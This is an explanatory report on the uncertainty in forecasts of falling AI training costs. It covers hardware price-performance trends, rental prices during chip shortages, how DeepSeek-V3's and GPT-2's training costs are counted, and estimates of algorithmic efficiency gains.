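# Uncertainty in forecasts of falling AI training costs and in the dates when capabilities become widely available

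## Background: the falling cost of reaching a fixed level of capability

Developers train an AI model by feeding it data in batches and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, after each batch. Nearly all of this work is arithmetic on specialised chips. A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. More training compute generally makes a model more capable, but it also costs more. A forecast of falling training costs is an estimate of what a developer will have to pay, at some later date, to train a model as capable as one that already exists. Such forecasts help in estimating how long a capability will stay with the few organisations that can afford to build it today.

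The largest training runs cost more every year, even though the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability is falling. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard by the research group Epoch AI (last updated November 2026), puts the growth in training costs at 3.5× a year for frontier models, those among the most capable at their date. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found growth of 2.4× a year, measured from 2016. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) gives both rates and dates the faster one from 2020, which suggests that spending growth sped up. Epoch AI estimates that training cost about $2 million for GPT-3 in 2020, $40 million for GPT-4 in 2023 and $500 million for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, all in 2023 dollars. If growth continues at the recent rate, the largest runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027, according to the *International AI Safety Report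 2026* (2026).

Repeating an older AI result keeps getting cheaper. In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, which cost about $43,000 at the rental prices of the day. In a note reproduced by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported beating GPT-2's score on a set of 22 language tests after three hours of training on a single eight-chip machine, for about $73. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or roughly 2.5× a year, which means that each year's cost was about 40% of the previous year's. The cost of training image classifiers fell faster. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a model to classify ImageNet photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly 4× a year. It also reports that the company Mosaic claimed in 2022 to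 match GPT-3 for a tenth of its 2020 price, a fall of about 3.2× a year. These examples are better evidence that costs are falling than of how fast they are falling, because all of them were chosen for publicity and the GPT-2 and ImageNet examples involve small models that were overtaken long ago.

The two trends are compatible because the falling cost is for reaching a fixed capability, while the rising cost is for training models at an advancing frontier. If a $10 million training run produces a model that solves 40% of some set of coding tasks, and an innovation then doubles what each dollar achieves, reaching the same 40% costs $5 million. But Dario Amodei, who heads the large AI developer Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that better models are so valuable that companies spend the original sum or more to train something smarter, rather than keep the savings. Spending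 therefore rises even as training a given capability gets cheaper, so billion-dollar runs are not evidence that old capabilities will stay expensive.

### The parts of the cost

The fixed-capability cost is what it costs, at a given date, to train a model that reaches a stated level of capability. It breaks down as follows:

fixed-capability cost = (compute required at the start ÷ efficiency gained since) × price per operation + other costs

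The compute required at the start is the training compute of a model that reached the capability at the date the forecast starts from. By convention, it covers only the final training run, which produces the released model, and excludes earlier experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs took about 10% to 23% of the research computing budget at three companies.

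Compute efficiency is how little training compute a given capability needs. Better algorithms, data and training techniques all raise it, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page counts them together. Forecasters know least about this term. Anson Ho, surveying the literature for Epoch AI in February 2026, found error bars for its growth from about 1.1× to 300× a year.

The price per operation depends mostly on hardware price-performance, the number of operations per second that a dollar's worth of chip delivers. Epoch AI estimates that this has improved 1.49× a year since 2023. The price per operation falls at the same rate only if chip utilization and the margins charged by rental companies stay constant. Other costs are those that do not fall with the number of operations, mainly research staff pay. Cottier and colleagues estimate that staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total cost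 of developing each of GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B.

Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and $40 million of hardware and energy, or about $1.90 per 10¹⁸ operations. Suppose, only for illustration, that efficiency triples every year and the price per operation falls by a factor of 1.49 a year. After three years, the required compute falls by a factor of 27, to about 7.8 × 10²³ operations, and 10¹⁸ operations cost about $0.57. Together, these changes cut the computing cost of training a model as capable as GPT-4 to about $450,000, a ninetieth of the original.

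If the project also needs $5 million of staff time that does not get cheaper, the total cost falls from $45 million to about $5.4 million. That is a factor of eight instead of ninety, and the yearly rate over the period drops from 4.5× to 2×. Most published rates leave out these other costs, and the longer the forecast runs, the more the result depends on them.

The same kind of calculation gives a rough check on the frontier figures. If spending on a run grows 3.5× a year and a dollar buys 1.49× as much computing each year, training compute should grow about 5.2× a year. Epoch's separate estimate is 5×. The agreement is a little lucky, since the price series starts in 2023 and the other two in 2020, but it suggests that the estimates are consistent with each other.

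### Halving times, yearly factors and logarithms

Sources state the same rate in several ways. Some give a halving time, the number of months in which a cost or a compute requirement falls by half. The yearly factor is 2 raised to the power of 12 divided by the halving time in months. A halving time of 8 months therefore gives about 2.8× a year, and the nine-month halving time that Pilz and colleagues cite for image classification gives 2.5×. Other sources give percentages, which are easy to misread because large falls are all close to 100%. For example, a 99% fall leaves a cost ten times lower than a 90% fall does.

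| Yearly factor | Halving time | Orders of magnitude a year | What is left of a $100 million cost after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 20.5 months | 0.18 | $30 million |
| 2× | 12 months | 0.30 | $12.5 million |
| 2.8× | 8 months | 0.45 | $4.4 million |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 | $0.8 million |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 1.00 | $0.1 million |

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the third column is the base-10 logarithm of the first. Forecasters work in logarithms because the quantities multiply. A cost that falls by the same factor every year is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and the slope of the line is the rate. Rates that multiply can be combined by adding their logarithms. In the GPT-4 example, 3× and 1.49× are 0.48 and 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, which sum to 0.65, or 4.5×. Halving times do not add in this way, and averaging them gives a wrong answer. Logarithms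 also suit the errors, because an estimate of this kind is typically off by a factor of two or three in either direction, not by a fixed number of dollars. On a logarithmic scale, an estimate that is three times too high is as far from the truth as one that is three times too low.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of more efficient training. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less investment over time, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given investment yields higher performance over time. They adapted both effects from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020), which defined them for the amount of data a model needs.

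Pilz and colleagues model performance, p, as a function of the money invested, i. Hardware prices determine how many operations the money buys, and algorithms determine how much performance those operations produce. They call the whole conversion from money to performance "compute efficiency", so the term covers both the price of chips and the compute a capability needs. Progress replaces the old function f₀ with a new one, f₁, for which f₁(i) > f₀(i) at every level of investment. When performance is plotted against investment, the access effect is the horizontal distance between the two curves, and the performance effect is the vertical distance.

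To show the consequences, they imagine three kinds of actor and a "Capability X" that a model acquires once it passes some level of performance. Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as companies that build AI into their products, spend significant sums without trying to lead. Compute-limited actors are individuals, academics and small collaborations. At first nobody can reach Capability X. Large compute investors can reach it after one round of progress, secondary actors after another, and compute-limited actors last.

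The budgets in this example are invented, because Pilz and colleagues give none. Capability X costs $200 million at the start, and the cost falls 4× a year. An investor with $100 million can afford it within the first year, by the end of which it costs $50 million. A company with $5 million can afford it in the third year, and an individual with $50,000 just before the end of the sixth. By the end of the third year, though, the investor's $100 million buys what would have cost $6.4 billion at the start. All three can reach greater capability over time, but their ranking stays the same.

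That result assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that each actor has only the models it trains itself. Pilz and colleagues later relax all three of these simplifying assumptions. Dropping the first two mostly helps the leaders, because their budgets grow much faster than other people's and they increasingly keep their methods secret. OpenAI published GPT-2's architecture and data in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023.

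Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, produces an access effect with little or no performance effect. Ho points out that it lowers the compute needed to reach an existing capability but does not let anyone go beyond the strongest model available with the same compute. The compute needed to imitate existing models can therefore fall quickly without the frontier advancing equally fast.

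Researchers disagree about whether the leaders will stay ahead. Pilz and colleagues themselves allow for performance ceilings. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and have had little room to improve since. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue more broadly for convergence. They reason that each further multiplication of compute improves a model's prediction of text by less than the one before, so even a developer whose budget grows exponentially faster than its rivals' will end up with little advantage. They assume that text prediction on a fixed body of data is a fair proxy for the capabilities people care about. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes the evidence on the gap as sparse, ambivalent and sensitive to how one values different levels of capability. A forecast for a fixed capability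 doesn't need to settle this dispute, because it concerns only the date when a small budget reaches that capability.

### What "widely available" can mean

A capability may be widely available because many organisations can train a model that has it, run such a model, or use one as a service, and each of these depends on a different cost.

Training a model is the demanding case, and the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability applies to it directly. An organisation that can train its own model doesn't need anyone's permission to have it. *Sovereign by necessity?*, a paper on national AI programmes, concludes that a determined state can always build last year's model, though by definition that model trails what its adversaries may be using.

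Once a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone with enough hardware can download its trained parameters and run it without paying to train it. According to Epoch AI, open models that run on a consumer graphics card catch up to the performance of frontier models within a year. Pilz and colleagues stress that an open-weight release is irreversible, since the developer can no longer charge for the model or restrict its use.

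Using a model through a service requires even less, because users pay for each query and the model stays on the developer's machines. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen 13× per year since 2023, based on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That figure measures the cost of using AI, so applying it to a forecast of training costs would be a mistake. The developer also decides when access through a service starts and ends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer to the public.

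One capability can therefore have three dates of wide availability, years apart, so a forecaster needs to specify which one they mean. The forecast also needs to name a capability, a group and an access threshold, the budget at which the forecaster counts the capability as within that group's reach. The capability is the hardest of these to define. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, which is measured directly, such as by accuracy on a test set, from capability, meaning the problems a model can solve in the world. They warn that capabilities may appear abruptly while performance improves smoothly. In practice, a forecaster has to name a test and a score and accept that they are a proxy for a broader capability.

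The forecast date also depends on which costs the threshold covers. If a university laboratory wants to match GPT-4's original test scores for $1 million, the computing bill drops below that sum during the third year at the illustrative rates used earlier. If the $1 million also has to cover the $5 million of staff time, the total never falls within the budget, however cheap computing becomes.

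## The price of computing and what counts as training cost

Developers rarely publish what a model cost to train. Some publish chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss and about 6 million on the related H200 for the Swiss model Apertus-70B, but gives no dollar figure for either. Converting these figures to dollars requires choosing a price per chip-hour, and defensible prices differ several-fold.

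### From chip-hours to dollars

The simplest way to estimate training cost is to multiply chip-hours by a rental price. The Chinese developer DeepSeek did this in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and got about $5.6 million, a figure that drew wide attention because the model scored close to the leading closed models of the time. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Learning to predict 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) took 2.664 million chip-hours. Extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total, 2.788 million, by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The $2 is a conventional figure rather than a price DeepSeek paid, since it trained the model on its own cluster.

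*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) comes closer to DeepSeek's reported training hours for V3 than to its reported cost. Its general formulas give about 2.5 million GPU hours, only 10% below the reported number. It values those hours at $2.9 million, roughly half of DeepSeek's figure, because it assumes a much lower price per hour.

A developer that owns its chips pays for them once and uses them for years, so a single run should bear only part of the purchase price. Cottier and colleagues charge each run for the value the chips lose while it lasts:

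hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start of the run × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

If a chip's value falls in step with hardware progress, it declines at a yearly rate of 0.32. The rate applies to whatever value remains at each moment, so the chip loses 28% of its value over a full year. A $30,000 chip put to work immediately therefore costs about $1.10 an hour ($30,000 × 0.32 ÷ 8,760 hours in a year). If the run starts a year later, the chip is worth 72% of its purchase price and costs $0.80 an hour. The calculation also has to include the rest of the server and the network that links the servers. In the data, chips made up an average of 44% of the combined hardware and energy cost, other server parts 29% and the network 17%.

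The energy bill is the product of the electricity price, the chip's rated power, the fraction of that power it draws, a multiplier for the data centre's overhead (cooling and power distribution), and the chip-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 700-watt chip that draws 80% of its rated power in a building with 20% overhead uses about 7 cents of electricity an hour, so doubling the electricity price would barely change the total cost.

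Cottier and colleagues found that cost estimates based on public rental prices are about twice as high, on average, as those from their ownership method. They think the rental method overestimates what frontier developers pay, since those developers mostly own their hardware or negotiate private deals. The hardware's full purchase price is much higher than either estimate. They estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, compared with the $40 million they assign to the training run. The larger figure matters to an organisation that would have to buy a cluster of that size because it can't rent one.

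### Achieved speed and number precision

Two teams can use the same number of chip-hours and get very different amounts of arithmetic from them. Training a model like V3 takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter in use, and V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on any one token. The main stage of training therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations over 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 340 trillion operations per second on each chip. DeepSeek thus achieved around 35% of the H800's rated peak, which is about 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. A team that got half as much out of the same chips would need twice the hours and pay twice as much.

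The comparison also depends on numerical precision, because chips work faster on numbers stored in fewer bits. DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the rated peak is twice as high as for 16-bit numbers, and reached 17% of that higher peak. Published hardware trends treat precision differently. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit speed, although developers now train with faster, less precise formats. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman found that 16-bit speed grew 1.36× a year and 32-bit speed grew at a similar pace, with extra gains from formats and circuits designed for machine learning.

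Those extra gains are large but come in single steps. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed, but developers who have moved from 16 bits to 8 cannot make the same move again. Treating a change of precision as a separate factor of up to two is therefore safer than including it in a yearly rate and projecting that rate forward.

### The hardware trend

Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49× a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.36× to 1.66×. For each quarter, its researchers divided the total rated performance of the chips sold by the money spent on them, in constant dollars. They multiplied each chip's speed by the number of bits it works on, so a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic that doubles the speed leaves the measure unchanged. Without the inflation adjustment the rate is 1.45×, which is the better figure for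 a budget that doesn't rise with inflation.

Older estimates are a little lower. Epoch AI earlier found that price-performance doubled every 2.07 years for graphics chips used in machine learning and every 2.46 years for graphics chips in general, or 1.40× and 1.33× a year. Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, estimated 1.3×. Epoch also estimates that Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016. That is roughly 1.5× a year, which supports the newer figure. All of these estimates lie between 1.3× and 1.5×, a much narrower range than the error bars of 1.1× to 300× that Ho found for compute efficiency.

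The trend is much less steady from one year to the next. Price-performance improved at only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A one-year forecast that assumes the average rate could therefore be off by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 in either a slow year or a fast one. Over five years, these variations mostly average out.

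The amount of computing a dollar buys also depends on the buyer. Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay manufacturing partners to make them, so their price doesn't include Nvidia's margin. According to Epoch's figures, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of a GB300, though Epoch warns that an outside buyer would probably pay more for the TPU. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules for China, delivered about a seventh of the GB300's performance per dollar in 2025. Forecasts for Google and for a Chinese university should therefore start from different prices, even if both prices fall at the same rate.

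The series covers only chips, not servers or networks, whereas Epoch AI divided the price of a complete eight-chip server by eight in an earlier estimate. The series also stops at the end of 2025, just before servers became much more expensive.

### Rental prices when chips are scarce

When a new chip does the same work for less money, the rent on older chips should fall. Carmen Li, who heads the price-tracking company Silicon Data, said in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that prices fell for all chips in 2025 and that many people expected the decline to continue forever. In the first months of 2026, however, on-demand rents for both old and new chips rose 15% to 20%.

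Contract prices rose further. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. If the rent had followed Epoch's hardware trend over those five months, it would have dropped to about $1.44. The actual price was 63% above that, enough to cancel a little over a year of hardware progress.

SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to several causes. Companies were using far more AI, especially agents and image and video generators, so training runs had to compete with paying customers for chips. Memory prices had risen to four or five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than the extra cost of memory, which led some operators to delay new clusters. Large AI developers also renewed their leases on old chips, which kept those chips off the market. Some H100s were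 leased again at the same rent as two or three years earlier. The ownership formula would have put such a chip at roughly half its original value, so in a shortage it understates what a developer gives up by using a chip for training.

A shortage affects small buyers most. SemiAnalysis notes that AI laboratories secure huge amounts of capacity on four- or five-year contracts, while smaller customers rent for shorter terms. Half of the providers it asked had no H100s or H200s left, even for a request of 64 chips. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some businesses were worried enough about future supply to pay more than the current on-demand price to reserve it.

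Rents were still rising in the autumn. IntuitionLabs found that the cloud company Lambda listed an H100 at $3.99 an hour in October 2026, up from $2.99 in 2025. *直击英伟达财报电话会，Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (王 and 谭, 2026) reports that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said on the company's November earnings call that customers were renewing leases on H100-generation chips at up to twice the original price. Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying so. Within weeks, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply, so the shortage may already be easing.

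The rise was also uneven. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* compares posted prices for October 2024 and November 2026. The median hourly price rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest group of chips and from $1.35 to $1.60 for the group that includes the H100, while the oldest chips became cheaper. The mix of listings changes from month to month, so part of the increase for the newest group may come from more expensive models joining it.

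H100 rental prices vary even on a single date. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares that mid-October transaction price with a median advertised price of $3.53. Amazon's on-demand rate was $6.88, according to IntuitionLabs. Advertised prices can also be slow to change, because providers often let their chips sell out before raising them.

The price of using AI is no guide to the cost of training hardware. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) shows that charges per token fell during 2026 while chip rents rose, so a forecaster who used token prices as a proxy for hardware costs would have got the direction wrong. Kress argued that the two trends are connected, because cheaper tokens increased use so much that demand for chips rose.

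### Experiments, staff and other exclusions

DeepSeek stated that its $5.6 million figure for V3 leaves out earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out the cost of the R1 series, from which DeepSeek distilled reasoning skills into V3 during post-training. A developer without a model like R1 would have to build one, find a substitute or do without.

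Estimates of how much experiments add depend on what counts as part of the project. Cottier and colleagues assume that all the computing for one model, including failed attempts and evaluation, is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final training run. They based that range on GPT-3, OPT-175B and BLOOM, along with information about Meta's computing infrastructure. Denain and Wu found that final runs took 10% to 23% of research computing at three companies, which implies a multiple of about 4 to 10. The two ranges barely overlap, largely because a company's research computing also includes work on future models and on ideas that never reach a product. The lower range suits a forecast about a team repeating a known method, and the higher one suits a forecast about a company that has to develop its own.

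For the four models whose staff costs Cottier and colleagues estimated, computing hardware accounted for 47% to 64% of total development cost, energy for 2% to 6%, and staff for the remaining 29% to 49%. Excluding company shares from pay lowers the staff portion to 19–33%. These estimates are uncertain because Cottier and colleagues inferred the effort from lists of contributors, and for three of the models they assumed that a contributor could have spent from 5% to 80% of their time on the project.

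The table applies some of these conventions to V3. It uses H100 prices for the H800, which has the same rated speed but slower links between chips.

| What counts as the cost of DeepSeek-V3 | Million dollars |
|---|---|
| Hours and price from the formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* | 2.9 |
| Reported hours at the October 2025 contract rent of $1.70 | 4.7 |
| Reported hours at $2, DeepSeek's own figure | 5.6 |
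| Reported hours at the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 | 7.6 |
| Reported hours at Amazon's on-demand rate of $6.88 | 19 |
| DeepSeek's figure times 4, to include experiments | 22 |
| Buying 2,048 chips at $28,000 each, without servers | 57 |

The highest of these figures is about twenty times the lowest, though none of them is wrong. The purchase price of the chips is ten times DeepSeek's own figure.

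### Retraining GPT-2

Karpathy's retraining of GPT-2 is unusual because it measures the cost of reaching a fixed capability directly in dollars and counts that cost the same way in both years. The figures of $43,000 for 2019 and $73 for 2026 each cover one final training run at a rental price. Together they imply that the cost fell by a factor of 2.5 a year.

The hourly price contributed little to that drop. It fell from $8 per TPU to $3 per H100, a factor of 2.7, while the number of chip-hours fell from 5,376 to about 24, a factor of about 220. The fall in chip-hours reflects both faster chips and better methods. Karpathy, in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data without dividing the gain among them. If hardware improved at 1.4× to 1.5× a year, it would have cut the cost by a factor of about 10 to 17 over seven years, leaving a factor of roughly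 35 to 60 for everything else, or 1.7× to 1.8× a year.

The 2.5× rate may be too high, because OpenAI was not trying to reach GPT-2's score as cheaply as possible in 2019, and a leaner run might have been possible even then. The 2026 figure also omits the cost of the experiments that Karpathy and others ran to find the fast recipe. Karpathy thinks the rate is too low because further improvements are still quite possible, and some soon followed. RepoPilot, a site that summarises software projects, lists a time of 1.65 hours in March 2026, or about $40 at the same rental price.

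Shorter periods within this history give very different rates. An earlier reproduction by Karpathy, five years after the original, cost $672, according to 3DTested's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*, which implies that the cost had fallen by a factor of 2.3 a year. According to Willison's *nanochat*, slightly outperforming GPT-2 in October 2025 took 12 hours, at a cost of about $290. The cost then fell sevenfold in the five months to the March record. That drop came from a small group competing on a public leaderboard for one target, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a yearly rate for the field.

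### Errors in the level and errors in the rate

An error in the starting cost stays proportionally the same over time, while an error in the yearly rate compounds. If a forecaster starts from $5.6 million when the relevant figure is $56 million, every later cost in the forecast is also ten times too low, and the forecast date for meeting a given budget is too early. Hardware forecasts made with the two ends of Epoch's interval, 1.36× and 1.66× per year, differ by a factor of 1.2 after one year, 1.8 after three and 2.7 after five. They would take more than eleven years to differ by a factor of ten.

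In Cottier and colleagues' data on frontier models, the growth rate of training costs depends little on the accounting method. Their ownership method gives growth of 2.4× a year, while rental prices and purchase prices both give 2.5×, even though the dollar amounts differ from the ownership figures by a factor of two for rental and ten or more for purchase. Their choice of models had a larger effect. Excluding models trained on Google's TPUs, whose prices they had to estimate, raised growth to about 3× a year.

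This holds only if all the costs are calculated by the same convention. GPT-4's computing cost about $1.90 per 10¹⁸ operations by the ownership method. DeepSeek's figures for V3, published 21 months later, give about $1.62 at the rental price it assumed. These figures suggest that the price of computing fell by only 1.1× a year. Halving V3's price, to allow for the usual gap between renting and owning, raises the rate to about 1.6×. The adjustment is crude, but the difference between the two rates is wider than Epoch's whole interval for hardware.

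Scarcity can distort a rate in the same way when the period is short. Anyone who measured H100 rents from October 2025 to March 2026 would have concluded that computing was becoming more expensive. Over a longer period the effect mostly disappears. At Lambda's October 2026 price, Karpathy's three-hour run would cost a third more ($97 instead of $73), but the seven-year rate would fall only from 2.5× to 2.4×. For forecasts of several years, the steady hardware trend therefore adds little to the uncertainty about the rate. Scarcity and accounting matter more, and they mostly affect the starting level. A forecaster can reduce that error by stating whose costs the figure covers, which price it uses, and whether it includes experiments and staff.

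## Estimates of how fast the required compute falls

Compute efficiency is much harder to measure than the price of chips. Researchers infer it from released models, and for each model they need the training compute, a measure of capability and a release date. Developers often keep the training compute secret, and most tests become too easy within a year or two, so few scores can be compared over long periods. In the survey for Epoch AI, Ho named this shortage of good data as the main reason the published estimates have such wide error bars.

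Researchers work around the shortage in two ways. Some fit a single equation, which relates compute, capability and time, to data from all the available models. Others pick a level of capability, find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and measure how fast that minimum fell.

### Fitting a scaling law with a time term

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text, from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, started from this one:

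loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, and fitting the formula to data gives the other constants. Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" amounts that grow exponentially with the release date, so that a later model gets more out of each parameter and token. The fitted growth rates determine how quickly the parameters and data needed for a given loss fall. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two savings multiply. For example, if the parameters needed halved every 24 months and the data every 12, the compute needed would halve every 8 months.

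They gathered more than 400 language models with scores on three standard collections of text, and found complete information for 231 of them, covering 2012 to 2023. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and judged each by how well it predicted models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3).

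The formula assumes steady progress, but some innovations bring large jumps. The same team estimates that the transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7, which is nearly two years of average progress. It is also hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs in the fit, because the two arrived together. The estimated rate implies a total gain of around 22,000× from 2014 to 2023, but the data show no gain of even 10,000×. Ho and colleagues think this is partly because early researchers never trained their models on enough compute for such a large gain to appear. Their estimate covers only the text-prediction stage of training, so it leaves out all progress in post-training.

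### How one interval widened

The preprint's summary rounds the 95% interval to 5 to 14 months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the version of the paper published at the NeurIPS conference, gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. Ho's 2026 survey converts the same limits to yearly rates of 1.5× (a halving time of 22 months) and 64× (2 months) but presents them as a 95% interval, so at least one of the labels must be wrong. Ho explains that the interval widened because the data were updated and that the central estimate stayed the same.

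A hundredfold fall in the required compute would take between just under three and almost eight years with the preprint's interval, and between 13 months and 12 years with the later one.

The preprint had already given a reason to expect a wider range. When Ho and colleagues pooled the ten formulas that predicted best, the interval for the halving time ran from 1.5 to 17.6 months, or 1.6× to 256× a year. The narrow interval was valid only if their preferred formula was the right one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cites a 2024 study for a rate of 2× to 6× a year, which matches the preprint's limits.

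### From text prediction to benchmark scores

Predicting Wikipedia text is only loosely related to the abilities people care about. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They assumed that a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability, and that the score follows an S-shaped curve towards 0% or 100% as the two move apart. They then related capability, C, to training compute, F:

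C = k × log F + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the training recipe, meaning the algorithms and data. Estimating k requires models of different sizes that share a recipe. Only three families had enough data, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each, so the estimate of k comes from only 12 models. The average k was 0.168. With k fixed at that value, the equation gives b for every other model, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. To gain that much capability from compute alone, a developer would need about 6 times as much compute (e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168)). The compute required for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of about 6 each year.

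Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it matter. The same yearly gain of 0.297 would mean 4.4× a year if k were 0.20, as in the Llama 2 family, and 12× if k were 0.12, as in Llama 3.1. When Ho and colleagues recalculated b for each family as well, the central estimates were 4×, 5× and 20×, and the full range was 1× to 50×. They were suspicious of the highest figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

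They also tried other methods on much the same data. Estimating k from all models with known compute, regardless of recipe, lowered the rate to 2.7×. That is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better recipes, and this method attributes some of the recipes' effect to compute. An ordinary regression of capability on compute and release date gave 20×, so the choice of method changed the estimate by a factor of seven.

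*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) used a measure closer to practical work, the time horizon developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or 3.3× a year. Within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, it grew roughly as training compute to the power of 0.45. Without better methods, growth of 3.3× a year would have required about 14 times as much compute each year. Training compute grew more slowly, and Whitfill and colleagues attribute the rest of the improvement to efficiency gains of about 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9× to 37×. Their estimate includes the benefits of post-training, but the exponent comes from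 only two families, so it has much the same weakness as k.

### Tracking the cheapest model at each level

The second method measures the catch-up rate, which is how fast the smallest training compute known to reach a capability falls after a model first achieves it. This rate reflects everything that makes a capability easier to reproduce than to achieve first, such as distillation, training data written by stronger models, and knowing that the capability is possible.

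*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold on the index (5, 10, 15 and so on), it lists every model that reached the threshold with less compute than any earlier model that did. A straight line through those records, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives the yearly rate at which the compute required for that threshold fell.

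The median across thresholds was 16× a year, and an average weighted toward the better-documented thresholds was 57×. Rates for single thresholds varied widely. At a score of 20, eight models released over 28 months gave a rate of 8.6×. At 45, six models released within seven months gave about 30,000×, and at 50, two models released five weeks apart gave 2×.

Ho and colleagues (2025) had applied the same method to their own capability scale and found rates from 2× to 400×, with a median of 10×. They put these results in an appendix because they considered the method unreliable. Scher objected that the results used more models than the paper's main estimate, with its 12 Llama models. Ho and colleagues had also excluded distilled models from their main analysis. Scher thinks this is wrong for a catch-up rate, because developers trying to catch up will use existing models. Excluding distilled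 models raised the main estimate only from 5× to 6×.

A critic of Scher's analysis attributed the high rates to two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers were widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for weak methods. A trend line that starts from such a model falls steeply once a more efficient developer matches its performance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released about a week after Grok 3, passed the same threshold with far less estimated compute, but methods had obviously not improved that much in a week. Similarly, Ho and colleagues note that OpenAI released GPT-5 a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the required compute would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, a year.

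When Scher reran the analysis without the two disputed models, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The critic accepted that these models were not the main cause, but still argued that the method overstates progress and that such scattered results show it is unreliable.

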